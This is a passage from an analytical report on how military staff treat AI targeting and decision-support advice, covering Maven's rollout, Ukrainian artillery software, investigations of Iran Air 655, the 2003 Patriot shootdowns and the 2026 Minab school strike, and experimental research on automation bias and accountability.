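Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon and State Department on reducing civilian harm, told Newsweek that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards. Some of this checking is already possible, since Probasco notes that Maven can store assessments of the damage done by each strike. Analysts could match these with the original labels, the proposed weapons and the commanders' changes. The results would be far more informative than a count of targets, but still incomplete, because a drone can show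 that a building has collapsed without showing who was inside, and because rejected targets would have no strike to assess.

O'Connor reports that by July Cooper had told Washington that American forces had mostly exhausted the list of targets in Iran. Such a shortage might make commanders more willing to accept doubtful recommendations, as the demand for targets reportedly did in Gaza. It could also give staffs more time to review each recommendation. If the Pentagon tracked rejections, comparing the rates before and after July would show which happened.

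AI may have helped most with easier decisions. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force special operations, credited AI with warning aircrews of Iranian threats in two or three seconds. As with maintenance alerts, it can make sense to act on such warnings even if many are wrong, so aircrews' readiness to do so does not show how they would treat a recommended target.

### An order to use Maven

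In less than a year, Maven went from software that many units had chosen to software that the Pentagon expects everyone to use. On 9 March 2026, ten days into the war, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that the Maven Smart System become a programme of record, with its own line in the defence budget. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) gives the deadline as 30 September, the end of the fiscal year. Feinberg wanted to make "AI-enabled decisionmaking" the cornerstone of how the services command joint operations.

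A programme of record gives a unit some assurance that the software will still be available next year, which is a sensible reason to learn it. It doesn't oblige a commander to strike the targets Maven recommends. But as older systems disappear, a commander who distrusts Maven will have fewer other ways to see the battlefield, and may end up using Maven's own map to check its recommendations.

The Marine Corps has gone further and made one use of Maven compulsory. *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool* (Terrill, 2026) covers the June launch of ODIN, an application inside Maven that Marines must use for their situation reports, according to DefenseScoop. The corps opened Maven to all its commands in October, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026).

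Compulsory reporting makes user numbers a poor measure of how willingly troops use Maven. It had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS estimates about 80,000 a year later, based on Palantir's claim that the number has doubled every six months. A Marine who logged in every day before the mandate had probably found Maven useful, but one who does so now may just be filing a report. The mandate could still improve Maven's advice, because its picture of friendly forces depends on units reporting where they are and what they have.

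Training has lagged behind the software's rollout. Stenson (2026), in *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*, describes a week of instruction for future Maven trainers that ended on 27 February, the day before the war began. Instructors were then still developing a standard eight-hour course for operators. Mike Clowser, who leads the training plan, said the Army was fielding Maven so fast that it needed to deliver training as quickly as possible. Officers at the Army's staff college will also study Maven as part of their main course.

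Eight hours is enough to learn the software's controls, but learning when it tends to be wrong takes longer. The soldiers in Scarlet Dragon learned this over repeated exercises with developers present. CSET recommends that operators involved in lethal operations pass an examination for an official qualification, that units renew their certification regularly, and that a designated officer record flaws and user mistakes. Stenson describes hands-on practice in the eight-hour course but mentions no examination.

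Operators will also have to keep relearning the system. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon now requires adoption of new frontier models within 30 days of their release. Claude powered Maven's language features at the start of the war, but the Pentagon ordered its contractors to stop using the model after Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. DefenseScoop reported that by the autumn the department was about to move all its classified work off Anthropic's models. An analyst who had spent months learning which of Claude's answers to doubt would have to start again with a model that makes different mistakes, even though the screen would look much the same.

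### Delta and GIS Arta

Ukraine's best-known command software began as volunteer work. Aerorozvidka, a group that started flying drones for the army in 2014, built the early versions of Delta, a shared map of enemy positions reported by drones, sensors and soldiers. During the same years of fighting in the Donbas, Ukrainian programmers developed GIS Arta, which directs artillery.

GIS Arta gives the more specific advice. A drone crew or observer reports a target, and the software works out which of the available guns, mortars or rocket launchers can best hit it. The guns can be far apart, which makes them harder for Russian artillery to destroy together. Press reports in 2022 compared the system to a taxi app and credited it with cutting the time from spotting a target to firing from about 20 minutes to about one.

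Much of the time GIS Arta saves was previously spent on radio calls and map work, so it resembles the Jigsaw tanker planner more than Lavender. A person has usually seen the target, and the software only recommends who should shoot. A battery commander can judge that recommendation from personal knowledge of the battery, and may decline a mission because the guns have six shells left or a Russian drone is overhead. Neither the one-minute figure nor the American figures include such refusals.

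Units that adopt software because it helps them survive give better evidence of willingness than units ordered to use it, and a front-line battery can abandon a bad tool faster than a ministry can cancel one. On this point, Maven differs from the Ukrainian systems mostly in timing. Soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps also shaped their software, by complaining directly to programmers, before the Pentagon formally adopted it. Delta was likewise in use before Ukraine's government formally approved it for the whole armed forces in February 2023.

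## Three incidents with deaths: Iran Air 655, the Patriot shootdowns and the Minab school

Armed forces rarely publish how often officers refuse a system's advice, but after a disaster investigators sometimes reconstruct a single decision minute by minute. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, supposedly because its crew ignored correct data. In 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft after their computers misclassified the planes as missiles. In 2026, missiles hit a school in Minab, Iran, on a day when American forces were using Maven to plan strikes. Investigations of disasters show what people saw before they fired, but not how often crews trust software too much or too little, because nobody investigates the days when nothing goes wrong.

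### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. Its Aegis combat system tracked aircraft by radar and displayed them to a crew in a control room. At 10:17 an Iran Air Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Seven minutes later the Vincennes fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

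The Navy's formal investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty (1988), compared the crew's memories with the ship's recorded data. The sequence was roughly as follows:

1. Aegis picked up the aircraft soon after take-off. Standing procedure was to treat it as "unknown, assumed enemy".
2. The airliner's transponder sent a civilian code. An operator also reported a military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and word spread through the control room that an F-14 was coming.
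3. A sailor looked through a timetable of civilian flights and didn't find this one, which had left 27 minutes late.
4. The ship radioed warnings, mostly on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive.
5. Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The recordings show that it was climbing, and had reached about 12,000 feet.
6. Captain Will Rogers gave permission to fire, about three minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing of a possible threat.

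Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed. The claim that the crew overrode correct system data is based on this finding but is only partly right.

The claim that people disregarded a correct system fits the altitude reports best. Aegis had the correct altitude throughout and showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew told Captain Rogers it was descending. However, Aegis did not identify the aircraft as an airliner or recommend holding fire, so there was no recommendation to override. Rogers was also listening to crew members while fighting a surface battle, and there is no sign that he compared their reports with the system's figures and chose to believe the crew.

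Besides disregarding a correct reading, the crew wrongly accepted a military code as the airliner's. Fogarty concluded that the operator had left the identification equipment aimed at the area around the airport after the airliner had moved away. The equipment probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground there, and the operator attributed its code to the airliner.

Fogarty blamed stress, fixation on particular tasks and an unconscious distortion of data. Once the crew expected an F-14, they interpreted later information to fit that expectation. The Aegis displays made this easier because the large screens did not show altitude. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing, an operator had to compare successive numbers on a smaller display. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, endorsed the report and recommended work on the displays.

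In *Sources of Power* (1998), the psychologist Gary Klein discusses another possible source of the error. When ships shared their radar tracks, the airliner's track number changed, and its old number went to an American aircraft that was descending far away. Someone who asked for the altitude under the old number would have received accurate data for the American aircraft instead of the airliner. If that happened, trusting the system more would have made the crew more confident in their mistaken belief.

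The captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides judged the aircraft to be no threat, partly because his ship had detected no fighter radar from it. He considered what an attacking fighter would be doing and noticed that this aircraft wasn't doing it, a judgement that did not depend on trusting Aegis more than Rogers did.

Nobody was punished. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, favoured a letter of censure for the officer who coordinated air defence, but Crowe and Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci overruled him. Rogers later received the Legion of Merit for his time in command. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting legal liability.

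### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot batteries defended coalition forces against Iraqi missiles during the invasion of Iraq. On 23 March 2003, a battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

According to the British Ministry of Defence's accident summary (2004), the Patriot computer classed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and showed it heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but received no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and the rules allowed them to fire in self-defence.

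The crew had checked the classification in the one way readily available to them, but the check was weak. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The communications equipment that would have linked the battery to its headquarters was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture that might have shown a British aircraft coming home.

The British board also criticised the software and the training. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and were too broad for the few that Iraq might have had. The crew's training had concentrated on recognising generic threats and not prepared them to spot false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have changed its classification as the Tornado's flight path changed. Waiting would have been dangerous if the missile was real, and the crew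 could not judge whether waiting or firing was the greater risk without knowing how often such alarms were false.

On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had classed the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the launchers were on standby and an officer ordered them to "ready" without meaning to authorise a launch. The system was in auto-fire mode, so it launched the missiles automatically. In Scharre's account, it is unclear whether anyone decided to fire.

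The two shootdowns therefore involved different kinds of acceptance. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado accepted the system's classification and fired, which was an error of commission. If Scharre is right, the unit near Karbala believed the warning enough to prepare its launchers, but the system then fired automatically. Better judgement about when to fire would not have saved White unless someone also knew what mode the system was in.

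The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon on technology, reviewed Patriot's performance in a January 2005 report. It found that the system had done well against ballistic missiles but had serious weaknesses in identifying friendly aircraft and in showing crews what was in the airspace. Patriot's procedures were largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That made sense for a war with many incoming missiles and few friendly aircraft, but in Iraq the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriot had nine ballistic missiles to engage.

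Those numbers turn even rare mistakes into a large share of the alarms. Suppose that Patriot misclassified one sortie in 10,000 and recognised every real missile:

false alarms = 41,000 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 4

share of alarms that are false = 4 ÷ (4 + 9) ≈ 31%

A crew could see the system handle thousands of aircraft correctly and still be wrong to trust its next alarm. Alarms for anti-radiation missiles were even less likely to be right. The Iraqi air force flew no sorties in the war, so nearly all of those alarms were bound to be false, however well the software had performed in tests.

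The British board and the Defense Science Board looked for causes and did not assign guilt. There is no public record of the US Army punishing anyone for either shootdown.

### What hit the school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's parallel military force, according to Air Force Times. Missiles hit both sites on 28 February 2026, a school day and the first day of the American and Israeli attack on Iran.

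The fullest official account comes from a fact-finding mission that reports to the UN Human Rights Council. According to *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026), published by the campaigning site YAC News, the mission examined satellite images, videos and munitions, and counted seven detonation points across the school and the base. It found that a Tomahawk cruise missile struck the school's lower floor, and that a second munition then hit the upper floor, where children had moved.

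The mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, so the damage did not come from a missile that missed the base. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, an Associated Press report, reports the same finding. The finding is consistent with a targeting error, because someone can aim accurately at a building and still be wrong about what it is. Just Security notes that the United States is the only country in the war known to operate Tomahawks.

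President Trump first blamed Iran for the strike, then said he was uncertain, and later promised to accept the Pentagon's findings, Hürriyet Daily News reported. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, conceded on 19 May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. The administration has not directly accepted responsibility. When the UN report came out in September, the White House and the State Department rejected it.

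Death tolls for the Minab school strike differ, but all are far higher than the three deaths in the Patriot shootdowns. The UN mission reported 157 dead, including 123 children. Minab's prosecutor counted 156, including 120 schoolchildren. The Associated Press cites Iranian state media for a total of 168 dead, while The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* cites the same media for 168 children and 14 teachers, or 182 in all.

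### An old label in the target records

A preliminary American inquiry reportedly traced the strike to outdated records. According to Just Security, the error was that the Defense Intelligence Agency still coded the site as military. An American official and another person briefed on the inquiry told reporters that old intelligence was the likely cause. The Pentagon has not published the inquiry, so these accounts rely on people who have seen or heard its findings.

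The building had once been part of the base. It had plainly changed by the time of the attack:

- Between 2013 and 2016, a fence went up between it and the base, as The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images.
- By 2017, an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth, according to a Washington Post analysis that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried.
- In 2019, an American analyst flagged the changes at the site.
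- Before the war, the school had its own website and was active on social media, Reuters found.

The analyst's note is the most troubling item because someone in the American system had noticed the change almost seven years earlier. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing a Los Angeles Times report, says investigators found two central failures: the note was missed, and the relevant systems did not share information. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that the military had delayed an intelligence review tied to the strike.

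In March, people briefed on the inquiry told The New York Times that they did not yet know who had failed to verify the data, and there is still no public answer. This matters for accountability because the person who let the record go out of date and the commander who approved the target list may never have seen what the other was responsible for.

### Did Maven recommend the school?

More than 120 House Democrats put this question to the Pentagon on 12 March. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* gave an early answer, citing sources who blamed people and outdated information. Reviewers had little reason to doubt that the area was military unless they compared old and new satellite photographs. Semafor could not establish whether anyone had requested such a comparison.

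In October, Bloomberg reported a larger role for Maven. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises Bloomberg's investigation, which cited people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. Military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven included it among its recommended targets for the first day. The sources said some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the strike.

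Both accounts can be true. People had left the wrong label in the records, and Maven may have turned that label into a recommendation. If so, the software repeated an existing mistake about the building and may have made it more persuasive. An officer who saw the school on a ranked list could easily have assumed that a person or the software had checked it recently.

The published accounts do not establish what Maven displayed about the age of the record, whether its language model helped select the school, or who gave the final approval. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that, in his opinion, a human had made the decision.

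It is also unclear how long anyone spent on the target. Bloomberg reported that Maven cut work on proposed target lists from hours to minutes, but planners could have checked the first day's targets before the war began. If comparing old and new images took half an hour per target, checking 1,000 targets would have taken 500 hours, or five ten-hour days for ten analysts. Checking a random tenth of the list would have had only a 10% chance of including the school. A better short check would have started with targets that had old records and civilian buildings nearby.

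The Pentagon employed civilian-harm specialists to look for this kind of danger, but Bloomberg reported that they did not assess the site, and it linked their absence to staff cuts. According to Shoker and Dorsey's *Testing the Limits*, the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from about 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year.

The same centre had worked on software for this problem. According to the Pentagon, it developed a layer of civilian information for Maven and an AI assistant that cut the time needed to validate such information by 97% in an Army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey object that a faster check is not necessarily more accurate, and ask why the military was not already using these tools if they protect civilians.

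### The inquiry and the hearing

The Pentagon opened its full investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. By July lawmakers were demanding the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Representative Jason Crow asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to give a release date by the 26th. Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The findings remain unpublished, and no disciplinary action is publicly known.

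The congressional hearing on AI targeting that Oliverio covered took place on 16 September, the day before the UN mission published its report. Minab may be an example of the weak human control that witnesses warned about, because a person can formally approve a target without any information that would lead them to reject it.

The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, but news accounts differ on whether the crime was an indiscriminate attack (Associated Press) or an attack directed at a civilian object (EconoTimes). The finding is not legally binding, though prosecutors could eventually use the evidence in an international court.

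### Would more trust or less have helped?

The table lists what was wrong in each case. Its F/A-18 entry relies on Scharre's account, and its Minab entry relies on reports about the unpublished inquiry.

| Incident | Correct information available | Wrong information | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | Altitude, climb and civilian code | Military code from another aircraft; reports of a descent | Believed an F-14 was attacking and fired |
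| Tornado | None that the crew could readily see | Classification as an anti-radiation missile | Queried it, got no reply and fired |
| F/A-18 | Not established publicly | Classification as a ballistic missile | Readied the launchers, which fired automatically |
| Minab school | The 2019 note, recent images and the school's website | Label as a military site | Approved the target |

More attention to Aegis would probably have saved the airliner, but more trust in the ship's equipment generally might not have, because the crew also trusted a military code that the equipment had received. They needed to notice that two readings disagreed. A display that marked the aircraft as climbing would have helped more than an instruction to believe the computer.

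The Tornado shootdown is the clearest case for trusting software less, but a sceptical crew would still have needed a way to check the warning in the one minute available. It could have asked headquarters about friendly aircraft if it had a working link. Without that link, a crew that doubted every warning might have saved the Tornado and later lost its own battery to a real missile.

In Minab, distrust of Maven would have helped only if it had led someone to look at a recent photograph. An officer who rejected Maven's list and asked the staff to make another by hand would have sent them back to the same military records, which still listed the school as a naval facility. The new list would have taken longer and contained the same mistake. Checking a recent photograph would have been just as valuable for a target proposed by a human. Bloomberg's report of excessive confidence in Maven is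 important, but it does not show that a more sceptical staff would have spared the school.

The time available also differed greatly. Rogers had less than four minutes and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about one, and both believed they were defending themselves. The officers who planned the first day of strikes on Iran faced no incoming missile, so a need to decide within a minute does not explain why they accepted the school as a target.

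### What changed afterwards

Accidents changed firing rules and equipment, but there is little good evidence that they changed how much commanders relied on software. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The Stark had not fired back, and the Navy removed its captain from command. American rules in the Gulf then put more emphasis on firing before an attacker did, and the Vincennes was operating under those rules. Rogers also had a recent example of what could happen to a captain who waited, which may have mattered more than his opinion of Aegis.

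After Iran Air 655, the Navy funded a long research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. Its researchers studied how crews interpret ambiguous aircraft, and developed new displays and team training. The programme was a sensible response to Fogarty's findings, but it does not show whether captains in later crises believed Aegis more often, or whether they believed it only when they should have.

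The Patriot shootdowns had a more direct effect on procedure. The launchers near Karbala were reportedly on standby as a precaution after the loss of the Tornado. If so, the standby rule made crews less likely to fire too readily, but the system could still fire by itself once someone gave the order to get ready. The Defense Science Board later recommended more operator involvement and control, which it said would require changes to software, displays and training.

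There is no comparable public evidence from Minab. The Pentagon has announced no rule that would stop Maven from recommending a site with an old record, or require a recent image before a strike. It ordered that Maven become a permanent programme nine days after the strike on the school, before the inquiry had reported. Former officials told O'Connor in November that the AI systems used against Iran had largely performed as programmed, and that the humans behind them may have been unable to keep up. In the school's case, a system performing as programmed may have passed on a label that was about ten years out of date.

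## How answering for deaths affects willingness to follow advice

The United States has not publicly punished anyone for shooting down Iran Air 655, for the Patriot shootdowns or for the Minab strike. Commanders still know that investigators may ask why they approved an attack. This could make them wary of a machine's advice or glad to have it, depending on which answers they expect investigators to accept.

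### What the law asks of a commander

The fullest statement of the rules on attacks is in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, from 1977. The United States and Israel have not joined it, but they accept many of its rules as binding custom. People who plan or approve an attack must:

- do everything feasible to verify that the target is military
- choose weapons and tactics that avoid or reduce harm to civilians
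- hold back if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate
- cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive

Courts ask what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time. That information includes the software's recommendation and anything the commander knew about how often the software was wrong. How much checking is feasible also depends on the time available, so courts expect more of it from someone who has weeks to plan than from a crew with one minute.

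Command responsibility covers only crimes committed by subordinates. Software is not a subordinate in this sense, because it has no intentions and so cannot commit a crime. A commander who approves a strike on software's advice is directly responsible for ordering the attack.

Direct criminal liability usually requires intent, and an honest mistake about a building is not normally a war crime. An officer who trusts bad advice in good faith therefore has less to fear from an international court than from an inquiry, a lost command or a charge of dereliction of duty. This wider accountability probably weighs more on an officer deciding whether to follow a recommendation.

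People who follow a machine carelessly can still be blameworthy. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026) distinguishes people who follow a machine without checking easily available contrary evidence from people who know of such evidence and follow the machine anyway. It links the failure to check with negligence. Whoever designed the screen partly determines how much evidence is easily available.

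The software cannot be held even partly responsible. The International Criminal Court tries only people, and a program cannot be imprisoned or demoted. A state may owe compensation and a manufacturer may face a lawsuit, but the officer still has to explain the decision.

### Three predictions about blame

An officer who expects to be questioned may refuse advice that would be hard to justify. "The computer recommended it" is a weak answer if the officer cannot explain why it did. On this view, accountability leads to more refusals, especially when a system gives no reasons. Israeli personnel were warier when many civilians were at risk, which fits this prediction, although that experiment did not vary accountability.

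Cummings (2006) predicted nearly the reverse in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, arguing that a computer interface can act as a "moral buffer" that lets people distance themselves from the harm they cause. One example is APACHE, a hospital system that estimates whether further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant it for consultation, but overworked doctors who have seen it make many accurate predictions could come to feel that the computer decided to end life support. A commander could likewise feel that the software chose the target.

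Cummings argued this but did not test it. Some of the support comes from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which 35% of participants refused to keep giving electric shocks to a person in another room, compared with 70% when they had to hold the victim's hand on the shock plate. Those experiments tested the effect of distance from the victim, and generals were approving air raids from distant headquarters long before they had decision-support software. Evidence that people shift blame to computers themselves is thinner. Cummings cites interviews with 29 male computer science students, who tended to hold computers at least partly responsible for errors.

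A moral buffer may reduce guilt, or it may give a guilty officer someone or something else to blame. The Australian Army Research Centre describes the concern that soldiers who can blame a technological aid have less incentive to be careful.

A third possibility is that refusing advice becomes the greater risk to a commander's career, because there will be a record that the software identified a threat and the commander ignored it. Officers have reason to worry about this, since the Navy removed the captain of the USS Stark after he failed to fire on an attacker.

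A simple calculation shows how all three predictions could be right in different armies. An officer who cares only about blame follows advice when:

chance it is right × penalty for refusing right advice > chance it is wrong × penalty for following wrong advice

Suppose that a mistaken strike really is four times as bad as a missed target. The penalties below are invented.

| What the officer expects from an inquiry | Penalty for following wrong advice | Penalty for refusing right advice | Follows advice that is more likely to be right than |
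|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties that match the harm | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Harshness towards anyone who relied on a machine | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Leniency, because the software recommended it | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Leniency, plus blame for ignored warnings | 1 | 3 | 25% |

Real officers also care about the people who may die, so their thresholds would move less than this. But the table shows that "more accountability" is too vague a policy, because it can lead officers to refuse either more recommendations or fewer, depending on which mistakes the army punishes.

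### Does accountability make people check?

Most of the experimental evidence comes from civilian research on flight automation. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a task in which students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. An automated aid told half of them when to press a button. They knew that the aid sometimes made mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right.

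On six occasions the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed 3.9 of the six on average, and only one of the 39 in the analysis followed none. Those who agreed afterwards that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" tended to make more of these errors, with a correlation of 0.66. This strong correlation looks like moral buffering, but because the students answered after the task, some may have agreed because they had noticed themselves relying on the aid.

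Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) then tested accountability directly by telling some students in a similar flight simulation that they would have to justify their strategies and results. Cummings reports that these students made fewer errors of both omission and commission and performed better overall. The benefit appeared when students had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, so an army that mainly holds its officers accountable for speed shouldn't expect the same result.

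Another experiment used a simulated combat identification task, which is closer to military work. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports that 52 students worked with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The less accurate aid led to more identification errors, except among students who had been made accountable. These students seem to have relied less on the aid when it was less accurate.

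Professionals did not respond in the same way. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues placed airline-type accountability demands on professional pilots in a simulator and found no significant effect on performance. However, *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports that students and pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors.

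Pilots already answer for their passengers' lives, so the prospect of an interview may have added little. The same could be true of a colonel who has spent twenty years answering to superiors. Being careful may also make people both check more and feel more accountable, in which case telling officers they are accountable wouldn't be enough to make them careful.

Checking also takes time. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, an experiment with 40 people who each worked with an AI partner, accountable participants took longer to decide and did worse on their own part of the task, although their partners did better. The delay matters less to a commander planning next week's strikes than to an air-defence crew.

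This body of research is also small. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two earlier studies of accountability in human-automation systems and noted that nobody knew how long the effects last. Wilkins also cites a review by Lerner and Tetlock that found accountability helps most when people learn of it before they decide and do not know what their audience thinks, but officers often know what their superiors think. If a general has demanded more targets, having to justify decisions to that general may encourage an officer to approve them.

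### Drone operators and the people who judge them

In *Influence of AI Behavior on Human Moral decisions, Agency, and Responsibility* (2025), Adriana Salatino and colleagues had military cadets play drone operators and decide whether to launch lethal attacks, given the enemies present and the risk of collateral damage. The cadets worked without AI, with an aggressive AI and with a conservative one. In the morally difficult cases, the AI's advice influenced their decisions, and they reported feeling less responsible with either AI than without one.

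The cadets accepted advice and felt less responsible, as the moral-buffer argument predicts, but this result does not show that they accepted the advice because they felt less responsible. An implicit measure of their sense of agency, the sense of having caused what happened, also rose in the difficult cases. How responsible people say they feel may not match how strongly they experience the act as their own.

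*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) reports a second experiment, with 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels. They had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack, with or without AI advice. They then saw the outcome and rated how responsible they felt, from −100 (not at all) to 100 (fully).

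| Condition | Mean rating of responsibility |
|---|---|
| Without AI | 75.2 |
| With AI | 69.1 |
| 15 seconds to decide | 73.3 |
| 4 seconds to decide | 70.8 |

The AI lowered participants' average responsibility rating by about six points on a 200-point scale. The drop is statistically reliable but small, so they still felt largely responsible.

Salatino and colleagues expected time pressure to make people rely more on the AI. Participants attacked in 60% of the morally difficult cases, and the researchers report no effect of the AI or the time limit on how often they attacked. But the attack rate is a poor test of reliance. If the AI recommended attacking in some cases and holding fire in others, participants could have followed it every time without changing the total. A count of how often they took its advice would show whether time pressure made them rely on it more.

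How long someone has worked with an adviser could matter too. *Robots in the moral loop* (2025) followed 62 American cadets through a three-month programme of working with a robot. About half moved towards the option that would save the most people after a robot or a human advised it, and most later shifted again when the advice changed. The cadets were evidently open to persuasion, but the robot's advice gave them no more protection from blame than a human's.

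The public's reactions affect what an officer can expect after a mistake. In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) ran three survey experiments with a representative sample of Americans. They varied how autonomous a drone was and asked how much people blamed its operator when a mistake killed civilians. People blamed the operator less when the drone was more autonomous.

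This supports the idea that a machine can shield an operator from blame, but the respondents may simply have thought it unfair to blame someone who had less control. The finding also concerns drone operators, and a commander who chose to use the autonomous drone might receive the blame that the operator escaped. The study measured public opinion, so it cannot show whether an officer who expects less blame accepts more advice.

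Civilian experiments come closer to testing that link. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, people divided money between themselves and someone else. Those who let an AI take part gave away less, and those who assigned more responsibility to the AI were more likely to involve it. Generous people used it more than selfish ones, presumably because they would have felt worse about keeping the money. If that carries over to war, the officers most troubled by killing could be the most tempted to let software choose. But keeping extra money is very different from approving a strike, and these participants chose to hand over a decision, whereas a commander usually receives advice without asking for it.

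| Study | Participants | Military? | Did it measure acceptance of advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka, Mosier and Burdick | Students | No | Yes, including wrong advice |
| Mosier and colleagues | Professional pilots | No | Yes, including wrong advice |
| Salatino's study of aggressive and conservative AI | Cadets | Yes | Yes, as a change in decisions, along with felt responsibility |
| Salatino's study of time pressure | Cadets and officers | Yes | Only indirectly; mainly felt responsibility |
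| *Robots in the moral loop* | Cadets | Yes | Yes, as a change in moral choices |
| Zwald and colleagues | American public | No | No, it measured support, trust and blame |

None of these experiments compared military personnel who had been told they would have to answer for their decisions with personnel who had not. Testing the three predictions would require that comparison. Researchers could make it at a staff college by telling only half of the officers that a panel of generals and lawyers would question them about each strike.

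### Delegating triage to an algorithm with the same priorities

In mass-casualty medicine, someone must decide whom to treat first, and some of those who wait will die. In 2022 DARPA began a programme called In the Moment to find out when people would delegate such decisions to an algorithm. It chose triage because experienced medics disagree about hard cases, so researchers can't simply count right answers.

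The approach starts with the person who might delegate:

1. Researchers give a medic a series of scenarios and infer the medic's priorities, such as how much weight to put on saving the most lives or on whether a patient caused the accident.
2. Developers adjust an algorithm to match those priorities.
3. The adjusted algorithm, an unadjusted one and human medics all respond to new scenarios.
4. Triage professionals see the responses without knowing who or what produced them, and say to which decision-maker they would delegate.

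Developers have made some progress in adjusting how language models make decisions. Brian Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, built 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes, including fairness, risk aversion and moral desert, and used prompts to steer models towards a chosen attribute.

A medic who delegates treatment decisions to a system accepts them in advance, without approving each one, so delegating requires more confidence than accepting a single recommendation. Willingness to delegate also depends on more than the system's skill. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, uses psychological research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman to separate trust in performance (is the system capable and reliable?) from moral trust (is it sincere and ethical?). A targeting system that reliably hits enemy vehicles but does not account for nearby civilians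 could earn trust in its performance and still deserve no moral trust.

In the Moment mainly tests whether shared priorities increase willingness. Hiding the source of each decision makes that test fair, which is also why the Army hid which plans came from CADET. But the blinded comparison leaves out that a medic in the field will know the decision-maker is an algorithm, and will know who must speak to the family of a patient who died waiting. Sharing an algorithm's priorities can also mean sharing its mistakes, so a medic who gives too little weight to children's faster deterioration may be most willing to delegate to an algorithm that does the same.

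### Nobody responsible, or the wrong person

Philosophers have worried more about who is to blame afterwards than about whether officers accept advice. In 2004 Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap". People are normally responsible for what a machine does because they control it and can predict its behaviour. A machine that keeps learning may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its user could have predicted. Matthias concluded that it would be unjust to hold the maker or user responsible, and the machine can't be responsible either.

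Rob Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons that choose their own targets in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that the programmers should not be blamed for a death, since they may have warned that the weapon was unpredictable, and neither should the commander, who did not choose the particular target. Punishing the machine makes no sense because it can't suffer. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone to answer for each death, so armies should not use such weapons.

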